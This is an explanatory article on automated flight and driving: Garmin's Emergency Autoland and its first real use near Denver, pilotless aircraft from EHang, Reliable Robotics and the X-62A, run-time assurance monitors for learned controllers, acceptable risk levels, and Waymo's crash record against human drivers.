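Garmin's Emergency Autoland, already installed in some smaller aircraft, can take over if the only pilot collapses. It can choose an airport, fly there, land and stop on the runway. It has more authority than the autopilots that land airliners in fog, because it also decides where to go.

The idea came from an accident on 25 October 1999, when a Learjet crashed in South Dakota after losing cabin pressure, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours. Phil Straub, who now runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the accident haunted him. By about 2011 Garmin had most of the parts it needed, including digital autopilots, navigation and synthetic speech. It began flight tests in 2014, made its first fully automatic landing in early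 2016 and received the system's first certification in May 2020.

### From the button to the runway

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a marked button. It can also start by itself if the pilot has done nothing for a long time, if the autopilot has recovered the aircraft from unstable flight and held it level for a while, or if the cabin loses pressure. In the last case, a separate function called Emergency Descent Mode acts first. By default, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet, where a pilot who has passed out may recover. If nobody responds, Autoland engages.

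The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) describes a delay before the system takes control, to allow for mistakes. The delay lasts up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button and two minutes after an automatic activation. A pilot can also disconnect Autoland at any time after that.

Once in control, the system sets the aircraft's transponder to 7700, the emergency code that controllers see on radar, and broadcasts a Mayday. It normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, this gives controllers time to move other traffic.

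Autoland looks for airports within 200 nautical miles, or closer if fuel is short. It ranks them by factors such as runway length, wind, weather and terrain. The airport must have a published satellite-navigation approach, and airports with a control tower rank higher. Autoland is unlikely to choose a government airfield or an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. It then plans a route around known terrain and, if it receives weather data, around storms.

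A synthetic voice reads a scripted message giving the aircraft's registration, position, chosen runway and minutes to landing. It repeats the message every five minutes on the emergency frequency, and more often on the airport's frequency when the aircraft is within 12 nautical miles. Cockpit screens show passengers the route and how to talk to controllers.

If the aircraft arrives too high, it circles until it has descended far enough. Autoland lowers the flaps and landing gear and follows satellite guidance to the runway, so it does not need an ILS beam. It uses a radio altimeter to time the flare. After touchdown it steers along the centre line, brakes to a stop and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines. A last message warns other traffic that the runway is blocked.

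Autoland cannot detect other aircraft and does not follow controllers' instructions. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, says Autoland can follow collision avoidance instructions from TCAS, but the FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority say it does not. Autoland will not abandon a landing if something is on the runway. Newer versions avoid airports that official notices clearly list as closed, but older ones may head for a closed runway.

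### Written rules with unusual authority

Published descriptions of Autoland suggest that engineers wrote its rules by hand. The Air Current reports that Garmin needed an "explainable algorithm" to choose the airport and control laws to fly the approach and landing. Control laws are formulas that turn measurements into control movements. Straub said crosswind landings were difficult because pilots correct for the wind intuitively, which is hard to translate into software. This is more of a problem when writing rules than when training a network on examples. The article also calls the system deterministic, but that doesn't rule out a neural network, which is normally deterministic too once its weights are fixed.

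Neither Garmin nor the FAA appears to have said outright that Autoland contains no machine-learned part, and Straub would not disclose the software's design assurance level. Such a part is unlikely, though, because when the FAA certified Autoland in May 2020, neither it nor EASA had an agreed way to approve one.

At a November 2020 webinar, however, Wes Ryan, the FAA's lead for pilotless aircraft technology, called Autoland the closest evidence of AI starting to appear in new aircraft systems, according to Aviation Today. He may have been thinking more of Autoland's authority than of its software. When the only pilot is unconscious, Autoland has roughly the authority of EASA's level 3.

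### The landing near Denver

Autoland was first fully used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. A workshop had installed Autoland that February. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet and that the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland then engaged automatically, and the system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

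Both pilots were conscious and could have disconnected Autoland. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes a company statement saying that the pilots left it engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored the system and were ready to take over.

The synthetic voice meanwhile announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. Its script includes that phrase whatever state the pilots are in. Another pilot in the area heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently wearing an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. One of the King Air's pilots said they could transmit only on that frequency, and someone replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. The tower controller, who described the King Air as having no radio, cleared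 it to land on any runway and held up other landings. The King Air landed safely at around 2:20 p.m.

It is unclear why Autoland engaged with two conscious pilots on board. According to the FAA, the system prompts the pilots after an emergency descent and takes over only if they don't respond. The pilots may have missed the prompt or decided not to answer it.

AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that the FAA said it was investigating. The NTSB said it was still collecting information to decide whether to investigate, according to a news report reposted on the forum aviazionecivile.it. Neither agency appears to have published findings by October 2026. Radio recordings and the flight track support the outline of the story, but the account of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer, which has an interest in defending them.

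The aircraft's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although US regulations let a captain deviate from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The manual did not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing. If a vehicle had been on the runway, the pilots would have had to see it, disconnect Autoland and climb away by hand, a fallback that the system's designers had assumed would not exist. The Air Current wrote that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame for a crash, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event.

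### Why an emergency system may take over completely

In its safety case, Garmin assumes that the crew can no longer fly, which Straub calls a "post-catastrophic" event. Garmin argued that airliner standards, with their duplicate equipment and one-in-a-billion limit, would put the system out of reach for most small aircraft. The FAA and EASA generally agreed to relax some of the standards, but Garmin and the FAA have not said which ones.

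Without an emergency autoland system, an aircraft whose only pilot is unconscious may fly on until it runs out of fuel (Franklin, *Emergency Autoland*, EASA website, 2021). Some such flights still end safely, as when a passenger landed a King Air C90A after the pilot had a cardiac arrest (AIN, *NTSB*, 2026).

An example shows how much the alternative matters. Suppose the only pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours. A passenger would manage to land one time in 20, and Autoland lands safely nine times in ten. All of these figures are assumptions. The rate of crashes caused by incapacitation is then

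without Autoland: 10⁻⁶ × 0.95 = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

with Autoland: 10⁻⁶ × 0.10 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

When no pilot can fly, the aircraft will almost certainly crash, so even an autoland system that crashed on one landing in ten would prevent about nine in ten of those crashes. An airline could not use a system with that failure rate for routine landings.

Unwanted activations reduce the benefit. If Autoland engages by mistake once in 100,000 flight hours, and one in 1,000 of those mistakes ends in a crash, the added risk is

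10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

That offsets only about 1 per cent of the benefit. But if one mistaken activation in 12 ended in a crash, the benefit would disappear, so a pilot must be able to cancel Autoland quickly. IFATCA describes a September 2024 case in which an unidentified object struck a Cirrus jet on its approach to Austin, Texas. According to preliminary data, Autoland activated twice, for 10 seconds each time. The pilot landed the aircraft safely.

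Routine use changes the calculation because the system would have to land on every flight. Suppose Garmin improved Autoland until it failed only once in 1,000 landings. As a backup, it would leave a risk of

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour,

which equals the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. If the same system replaced the pilot on one-hour flights, there would be one crash in every 1,000 flight hours, a million times as many.

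An emergency aircraft also gets help that could not be available to every flight. Near Denver, the controller kept other aircraft away from one that could not avoid them. If two aircraft under Autoland's control headed for the same runway, neither would give way. Straub told Digital Trends that existing infrastructure is designed for a controller speaking to a pilot, and that replacing pilots would also require new legislation and proof of safety.

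Companies that want to automate ordinary flights therefore face stricter requirements. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight on a small Cessna, told The Air Current that it is designing the system to meet the existing standards for automatic landing.

Ryan of the FAA described emergency use as a first step towards more regular and critical uses. He said the key to certifying Autoland was limiting where and how it could be used. But pilots may not keep to those limits, as the Colorado landing showed. The parachute that Cirrus fits to its light aircraft, which lowers the whole aircraft to the ground, is a precedent. It was controversial at first, and some pilots have used it when they might have been able to land. Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives since 2002, though that figure presumably includes some people who would have survived anyway.

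### More than 2,500 aircraft and one emergency landing

In 2020, Autoland was available on three models, all single-engine: the Piper M600, the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet. More than 800 aircraft had it by mid-2024, and over 1,700 by the time King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* covered the Colorado landing. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the total passed 2,500 in October 2026, across more than 15 models. Nearly 250 of those were retrofits.

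In 2026, the HondaJet Elite II and Embraer's Phenom 300EV became the first twin-engine jets with Autoland. Two single-engine turboprops, the Epic E1000 AX and the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, also gained approval that year. Pilatus had been delivering aircraft with the system installed since 2025, but the function still needed its own certification, according to Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*. Garmin expects approvals in 2027 on three more Cessna Citation jets and a Beechcraft turboprop.

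*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the Colorado landing was still the only recorded real-world activation. That count evidently leaves out the brief activations near Austin. Such a short record is not surprising. If 2,500 aircraft each fly 300 hours a year, they log a total of 750,000 hours. At one incapacitation per million hours, Autoland would be needed less than once a year.

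One success is very little evidence of reliability, because it rules out only success rates below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That is still useful, since in the example above Autoland would need to land safely only about 6 per cent of the time to do more good than harm. Showing a success rate of at least 90 per cent with the same confidence would require 29 successful landings in a row, which would take the present fleet about 39 years. The case for Autoland's reliability therefore rests mainly on Garmin's flight tests and failure analysis.

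The Colorado landing showed that the whole sequence could work after an unplanned failure, in a retrofitted aircraft and in bad weather. But two trained pilots were watching and ready to take over. No real emergency has yet tested Autoland with a frightened passenger pulling at the controls or an unconscious pilot slumped against them, and Franklin warns that it may not work if the controls cannot move freely.

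## Aircraft with no pilot on board

Autoland is a backup for a pilot, but an aircraft that takes off without one depends on its automation for the whole flight. Three projects have taken different approaches to automation. The Chinese company EHang has approval for a two-seat passenger aircraft with no pilot. Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft. The US military has let learned agents (programs trained by machine learning to choose actions) fly the X-62A, a modified fighter, with pilots on board.

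| | EHang EH216-S | Reliable Robotics' Caravan | X-62A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides | Software follows a route that people chose | Software follows a flight plan that people chose | A learned agent chooses the manoeuvres |
| What is learned | Not disclosed | Nothing on board, according to the company | How to manoeuvre against an opponent |
| Who can intervene | A crew on the ground | A pilot on board at first, later a remote pilot | Safety pilots on board |
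| Who bears the risk | Passengers and people below | The pilot on board, people below and other aircraft | Test pilots in both aircraft |

### EHang's passenger aircraft

The EH216-S has 16 electric motors, each with its own propeller, and takes off vertically. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) approved its design in October 2023, the world's first approval for an electric passenger aircraft of this kind, according to AIN's *China Issues World's First eVTOL Aircraft Type Certificate* (2023). EHang said the process included 40,000 test flights.

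No existing rules fitted a passenger aircraft without a pilot, so the CAAC wrote special conditions. China shared them with other countries in ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022). They require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and never to result from a single failure. Airliner rules use the same words, but the Chinese conditions give no number. In US guidance for small aeroplanes, "extremely improbable" can mean anything from one in a million to one in a billion per flight hour, depending on the aircraft. EHang had to agree with the CAAC on how to show compliance, and the figure they used does not appear to be public.

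The ground crew selects a route and the aircraft flies it by itself. The crew can also fly it manually, but the software must keep their commands within safe limits. The aircraft must detect terrain, obstacles and other unmanned aircraft, and be able to keep flying if it loses its data link. That link runs over mobile phone networks, and the conditions require more than one provider in case a network fails.

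The Chinese conditions rely less on a quick human response than an airliner's safety analysis can. If part of the propulsion system fails, the rest must keep working without immediate action by the ground crew. The aircraft may fly no higher than 120 metres above the ground, and if it lost all lift there, it would hit the ground in about

√(2 × 120 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 5 seconds.

The original approval also restricted where and when the aircraft could fly. CAAC's *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2023) requires at least two remote operators, who must keep the aircraft in sight. It allows flights only in daylight, in airspace closed to other traffic and over sparsely populated areas, and prohibits them in rain, snow and thick fog. These limits would suit sightseeing flights over a park better than a city taxi service, though later revisions may have relaxed some of them.

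The aircraft has not yet entered ordinary public service. Two operators have held certificates since March 2025 and have been running trial flights in Guangzhou and Hefei. An EHang executive cited in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (Yan, 2026) put the number of flights in Hefei at more than 5,000. When a reporter visited the Hefei site in July 2026, people could book a trial flight, but the operator did not have permission to sell tickets to the public (Wu, 2026, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*). EHang (2026) says approvals slowed after a serious accident in late June involving a light aircraft with a pilot on board.

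EHang also says the whole EH216 series has completed nearly 100,000 safe flights in 23 countries. If each lasted ten minutes, that would be about 16,700 hours. Even with no fatal accidents, that record could only rule out a fatal accident rate above about one in 5,600 hours. The safety case therefore has to rest mainly on analysis, as it does for airliners.

EHang says the EH216-S follows preset routes using satellite positioning and "intelligent navigation". There appears to be no public statement on whether any of its software is machine-learned. The aircraft is therefore good evidence that a regulator will approve a passenger aircraft without a pilot, but not that it will approve one flown by AI.

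### Reliable Robotics and the case for written rules

Robert Rose, chief executive of Reliable Robotics, told NBAA, the US business aviation association, "We don't use AI on the airplane." He said the company uses algorithms that will meet the FAA's existing regulations. This lets it trace its software to requirements in the usual way, without waiting for a new standard on machine learning.

The system is meant to handle everything from taxiing to braking after landing. It also checks flight plans against terrain and rejects any that would lead to a collision. Rose sees no research problem left to solve. He thinks the hard part is getting from a prototype that might fail once in 100 missions to a system that fails once in 100 million hours, which is a millionfold improvement if a mission lasts an hour.

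On 21 November 2023 a Caravan with nobody on board taxied, took off, flew a circuit and landed in California. The flight lasted about 12 minutes, according to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot*. A remote pilot supervised it from 50 miles away, with observers on the ground near the aircraft.

The company is first seeking a more modest approval. AOPA's *FAA approves path to Reliable Robotics autonomy certification* quotes it as saying that one pilot will stay on board for abnormal procedures. In 2022, the FAA accepted the rules that the system must meet. It later approved the detailed certification plan, which had taken more than four years to complete, according to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA*. The company still has to provide the evidence described in the plan. Goldstein's *Reliable Robotics Signs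 Purchase Agreement With Air Force* reports that the US Air Force agreed to buy the system for tests on an uncrewed Caravan from mid-2026. The FAA does not appear to have certified the system yet.

Machine learning can still help engineers on the ground. Jon Hanlon of Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone, told NBAA that he envisions a "static set of code" that draws on machine learning. If engineers use a trained model to find a good rule and then write it themselves, a reviewer can check it like any other. But if the static code is the trained network itself, frozen, it is what the FAA calls learned AI, and the problem of tracing it remains.

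### Learned agents in a fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft, so it can fly with unproven control software while keeping its original flight controls as a backup. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test AI agents that had learned air combat by trial and error in simulators.

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA said the safety pilots, who could switch the agent off, did not need to during these fights.

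A learned system therefore controlled a fast aircraft in manoeuvres that leave little time for correction. But 21 flights are too few to reveal rare failures, especially when the software kept changing. The Air Force also worked under much looser conditions than an airline. It flew in military airspace with trained test pilots who had agreed to the risk, and it needed permission to run an experiment rather than approval to carry the public.

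The X-62A had safety pilots, and its computers also disconnect experimental software automatically if the aircraft exceeds preset limits. Engineers have turned this idea into a general method for using controllers they cannot fully verify.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance pairs a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional or formal methods. The complex controller normally flies the aircraft, while a much simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave safe limits. If it is, a switching rule hands control to the backup.

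Suppose a network must never take an aircraft below 500 feet over flat ground. The aircraft is descending at 50 feet per second. The monitor and backup need one second to react, after which the backup pulls up with an upward acceleration of 16 feet per second squared, about half that of gravity. Stopping the descent takes another 3.1 seconds, so the whole recovery takes 4.1 seconds and uses

50 × 1 + 50² ÷ (2 × 16) ≈ 128 feet.

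If the altimeter can be wrong by 50 feet, the backup must take over at

500 + 128 + 50 = 678 feet.

The designers might add a warning five seconds earlier, at 928 feet, so that the network or a remote pilot can correct the descent first.

The monitor has to recalculate the takeover height continuously from the rate of descent. If the aircraft descends twice as fast, it needs about 412 feet to recover, and the takeover height rises to about 962 feet. The monitor also has to allow for the network steepening the dive during the one-second delay. The switching rule must also specify when the network gets control back. If that happened at 679 feet, the two controllers could hand the aircraft back and forth.

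Wide margins can make a backup take over too early and interrupt safe flying, much as the VC10's monitors disconnected working equipment.

F-16s have carried a similar system since 2014, except that a human pilot flies the aircraft instead of the network. The system compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map and, when a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had passed out under high acceleration.

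The attraction for machine learning is that the network no longer has to be almost perfect. Suppose it heads for the 500-foot limit once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or backup fails to stop it once in a million attempts. The combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

As with the Trident's three channels, a shared fault can undo this. If the network and the monitor use the same altimeter, and that altimeter reads several hundred feet too high once in 10 million hours, both could let the aircraft fly into the ground. That fault alone would occur a hundred times as often as the limit allows. The monitor needs sensors that stay reliable when the network's are wrong.

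The monitor also needs a limit that engineers can write down. "Stay above 500 feet" is easy to check, but "do not mistake a taxiway for a runway" is not. To catch that mistake, the monitor would have to recognise runways itself, which is the task the network was needed for. It could compare the aircraft's position with a map of the airport, but a map does not show a vehicle that has just driven onto the runway.

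Finally, a safe manoeuvre has to exist. Pulling up works over flat ground with a working engine. In a narrow valley, the aircraft may reach the limit too late to climb over the ridge ahead. An electric aircraft with an almost empty battery cannot climb away and wait. The backup could also pull up into another aircraft, because a manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft within one limit may break another.

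*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* assesses run-time assurance as a way to reduce risk and recommends further research on real-time monitoring. Reliable Robotics takes a different approach. Rose says its autopilot needs no separate protection because "the system is the envelope", meaning the autopilot itself keeps the aircraft within safe limits. A company can make that argument if it can verify the whole autopilot. If a neural network flew the aircraft, the company would need something else to enforce the limits.

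### How much risk is acceptable

Rose's target of one failure in 100 million hours is ten times the rate allowed for airliners, but it matches the limit for aircraft of the Caravan's type in FAA guidance from 2011, which sets the limit for catastrophic failures by class of aeroplane.

| Aircraft | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Light aeroplane with one piston engine | 1 in 1 million |
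| Light aeroplane with two engines or a turbine engine | 1 in 10 million |
| Heavier small aeroplane, such as the Caravan | 1 in 100 million |
| Commuter aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion |

The airliner limit is the same as the one for commuter aeroplanes. These differences do not simply reflect the number of people on board. With four people in the light aeroplane and 200 in the airliner, one fatal failure condition at its limit would cause an expected

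4 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour in the light aeroplane

200 × 10⁻⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour in the airliner.

The airliner's figure is 20 times lower even though a crash kills 50 times as many people. Regulators accept more risk in light aircraft partly to keep safety equipment affordable, as with Autoland. Airline passengers also expect more protection and have no say in how the aircraft is equipped.

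For a small drone, all the risk falls on other people, so it depends heavily on where the drone flies. Suppose one loses control once in 10,000 hours and could kill anyone within an area of 10 square metres. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, all outdoors, the expected number of deaths is

10⁻⁴ × 10 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

Over countryside with five people per square kilometre, the risk to people on the ground is a thousand times lower for the same drone. This is why regulators can let developers gain experience with AI on small drones. Hanlon told NBAA that the industry still has to show that its systems are safe enough without protections such as low population density and separate airspace.

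The same reasoning applies only partly to the EH216-S, because flying over sparsely populated land protects people on the ground but not the two people in the cabin.

### Who is responsible

On a conventional flight, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and direct responsibility for its operation. A remote pilot can have the same authority and responsibility, but may have less opportunity to exercise that authority. According to NBAA, one Zipline pilot could monitor up to six drones in the United States and more than 20 overseas, while the air taxi developer Wisk planned for one supervisor to oversee up to three aircraft. If each aircraft needs two minutes of attention per hour, a supervisor of three is busy for a tenth of the time, and a supervisor of 20 for two-thirds of it. Several aircraft may also need attention at once. Hanlon gives changes in weather as a reason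 for the pilot to step in, and a storm could affect all 20 drones at the same time.

Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong writes in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) that a person can be formally responsible for a decision without having had the time, information or technical means to influence it. Yi proposes that regulators specify which decisions a system may take by itself, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may take in an emergency for people to review afterwards. The proposal has no legal force.

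The FAA says that as automation takes over tasks from people, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system's designer, who must also state which duties remain with people. This is reasonable for a software fault, but many accidents have several causes. Suppose an EH216-S loses its data link, continues along its route as designed and hits a crane that went up that morning. The manufacturer designed the response to a lost link and the system that should have detected the crane. The operator chose the route and should have known about the crane, and the regulator approved the operation. The ground crew may have seen the danger on their screens but had no way to stop the aircraft.

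Compensation may be easier to settle than blame. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable for a passenger's death up to a fixed amount, regardless of fault. Domestic flights, such as those in Hefei, come under national law. To establish what went wrong, investigators would need a record of what the aircraft detected, what its software did and what the crew could see. The Chinese special conditions require both the aircraft system and the ground station to record important flight data using synchronised clocks.

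## Driverless cars: machine learning judged against human drivers

Machine-learned systems already carry paying passengers without a human driver. The best-known operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars use trained networks to recognise other road users, predict what they will do and plan a path. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the fleet has about 4,000 cars and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Regulators allow this even though engineers can't trace these networks' weights to requirements any better than they could for a network that looks for runways. The regulators' reasons have more to do with roads than with the software.

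### Why cars went first

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, declaring that each new model meets the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve the design before sale, as the FAA does for aircraft, but it can investigate later and order a recall. No federal standard covers how well software drives, so a company that fits its driving system to a car with ordinary controls mainly needs permission from the state where it wants to operate.

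Self-certification only partly explains the early start in the US, because European authorities, which approve car designs before sale, have also allowed some driverless vehicles on public roads.

A car can also stop. At 30 mph it covers 44 feet per second, and if it brakes at 22 feet per second squared, it needs

44² ÷ (2 × 22) = 44 feet

and two seconds. A driving system that no longer understands the scene can often just brake. An airliner in the same position has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, which may take hours. Stopping is less safe in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing, so developers began on city streets. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service to fix the way its cars handled construction sites, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Its cars went on working elsewhere.

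Human drivers also leave far more room for improvement than airline crews do. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024. Even an imperfect automated system might prevent half of those deaths. That would save more lives in a year than airline accidents worldwide take in decades at recent rates.

### Who watches the road

SAE International's standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels. The main differences are who watches the road and who is the fallback.

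| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives within its operational design domain | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within its operational design domain | System | System |
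| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | System | System |

The levels describe how work is divided between the human and the system, so a higher level does not mean that a system drives better. Waymo's cars are at level 4. An airliner's autopilot in cruise is closest to level 2, because the pilots have to keep watching.

Level 3 is the difficult boundary because the driver may be answering email when the system asks for help, and must then look up, work out what is happening and take control within seconds. People also monitor badly at level 2, as the complacency experiments found, but a level 2 driver who is paying attention already knows where the other cars are.

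If a car travelling at 130 km/h gives the driver ten seconds to take over, it will cover about 360 metres in that time. It must therefore either recognise a problem that far ahead or keep driving safely after the problem has begun. It can recognise a motorway exit or a patch of fog on a weather map early enough. If a lorry drops its load 100 metres ahead, the car has less than three seconds and must deal with the load itself.

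In aviation terms, a level 2 system can be fail-passive, handing the task back to the driver when something breaks. A level 3 system has to be fail-operational, at least until the driver is ready to take over. Its developer therefore has to build much of what a level 4 system needs while still relying on a driver who has stopped paying attention. That driver is less prepared to take over than the pilots of Air France 447, who were sitting at their instruments when the autopilot disconnected.

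### What the rules require

The main international rule for level 3 is UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, initially at up to 60 km/h and, since January 2023, at up to 130 km/h. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. When it reaches its limits, it must signal the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, the car can begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It can begin the manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure.

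Rules for fully driverless cars are newer. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation on driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UN vehicle regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one was not yet in force in October 2026.

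The forum adopted a parallel technical regulation for countries such as the United States, which must write it into their own law before it is binding. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and report on their performance in service. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system can do the whole driving task. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft set no single performance figure. In that respect it is closer to the Overarching Properties that the FAA is studying than to the one-in-a-billion limit. The international motoring federation FIA cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules do not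 amount to a "definitive validation" of the technology.

German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided that a technical supervisor can switch them off remotely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", though the government does not plan to implement it fully until the second half of 2027. The US has no federal approval process for driverless systems, but California requires permits to test them, to deploy them and to carry passengers. Since 2021, NHTSA has required operators nationwide to report crashes.

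### Waymo's record

Waymo itself publishes the largest comparison with human drivers, based on those reports. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
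| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The company takes the human figures from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate because police never hear of about a third of injury crashes. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever caused it.

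Waymo gives its 95 per cent confidence intervals in charts, but anyone can estimate them from the counts. The published reductions imply that its cars had about three serious crashes, where the human rate would have produced 58. If that human rate is exact, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85 to 99 per cent. For injury crashes, the counts are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 at the human rate, which gives an interval of 79 to 85 per cent. Chance therefore doesn't plausibly explain the reductions. Errors in the human benchmark, which the intervals leave out, could matter much more.

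The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. Operators had to report even the lightest contact, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent of incidents across all operators.

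That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio was 0.32 (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40), and for crashes with non-fatal injuries it was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's cars rarely drove into the back of other vehicles. Some categories had too few crashes to support a conclusion. Crashes with cyclists occurred at 1.19 times the human rate, but Waymo had only three, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69.

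Both analyses put the overall reduction in injury crashes at a little over 80 per cent, but their figures for individual cities differ. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90 per cent, in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues' figures for the city show a 76 per cent reduction, and only 35 per cent for police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Much of the difference comes from the human benchmark. Waymo puts human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS researchers, who used a wider area and did not correct for unreported crashes, put them at 1.27. This fivefold difference does not change the direction of the result, but it is a good reason not to quote the reduction to the nearest per cent.

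### What the comparison leaves out

Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's 64 crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect across several operators. Among crashes above a set severity, 66 per cent of those with human drivers involved an injury, compared with 28 per cent of those with driverless cars. When someone was in the driverless car, the share rose to 44 per cent. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap, although trips with passengers may also differ in route and time of day.

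This weakens the injury figures. But crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by as much as injury crashes did, and empty seats can't explain that drop, because airbags go off in a Waymo whether or not it has passengers.

Another objection is that new cars full of expensive sensors are being compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae cites critics who say the result mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo points to a study it carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent lower than for recent models. The comparison with recent models largely answers the objection about old cars, but not the one about distracted drivers, since people also drive recent models while distracted.

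Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of overall figures can act as publicity that plays down unusual failures and embarrassing traffic jams, according to Infobae. None of the tables above would include a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it.

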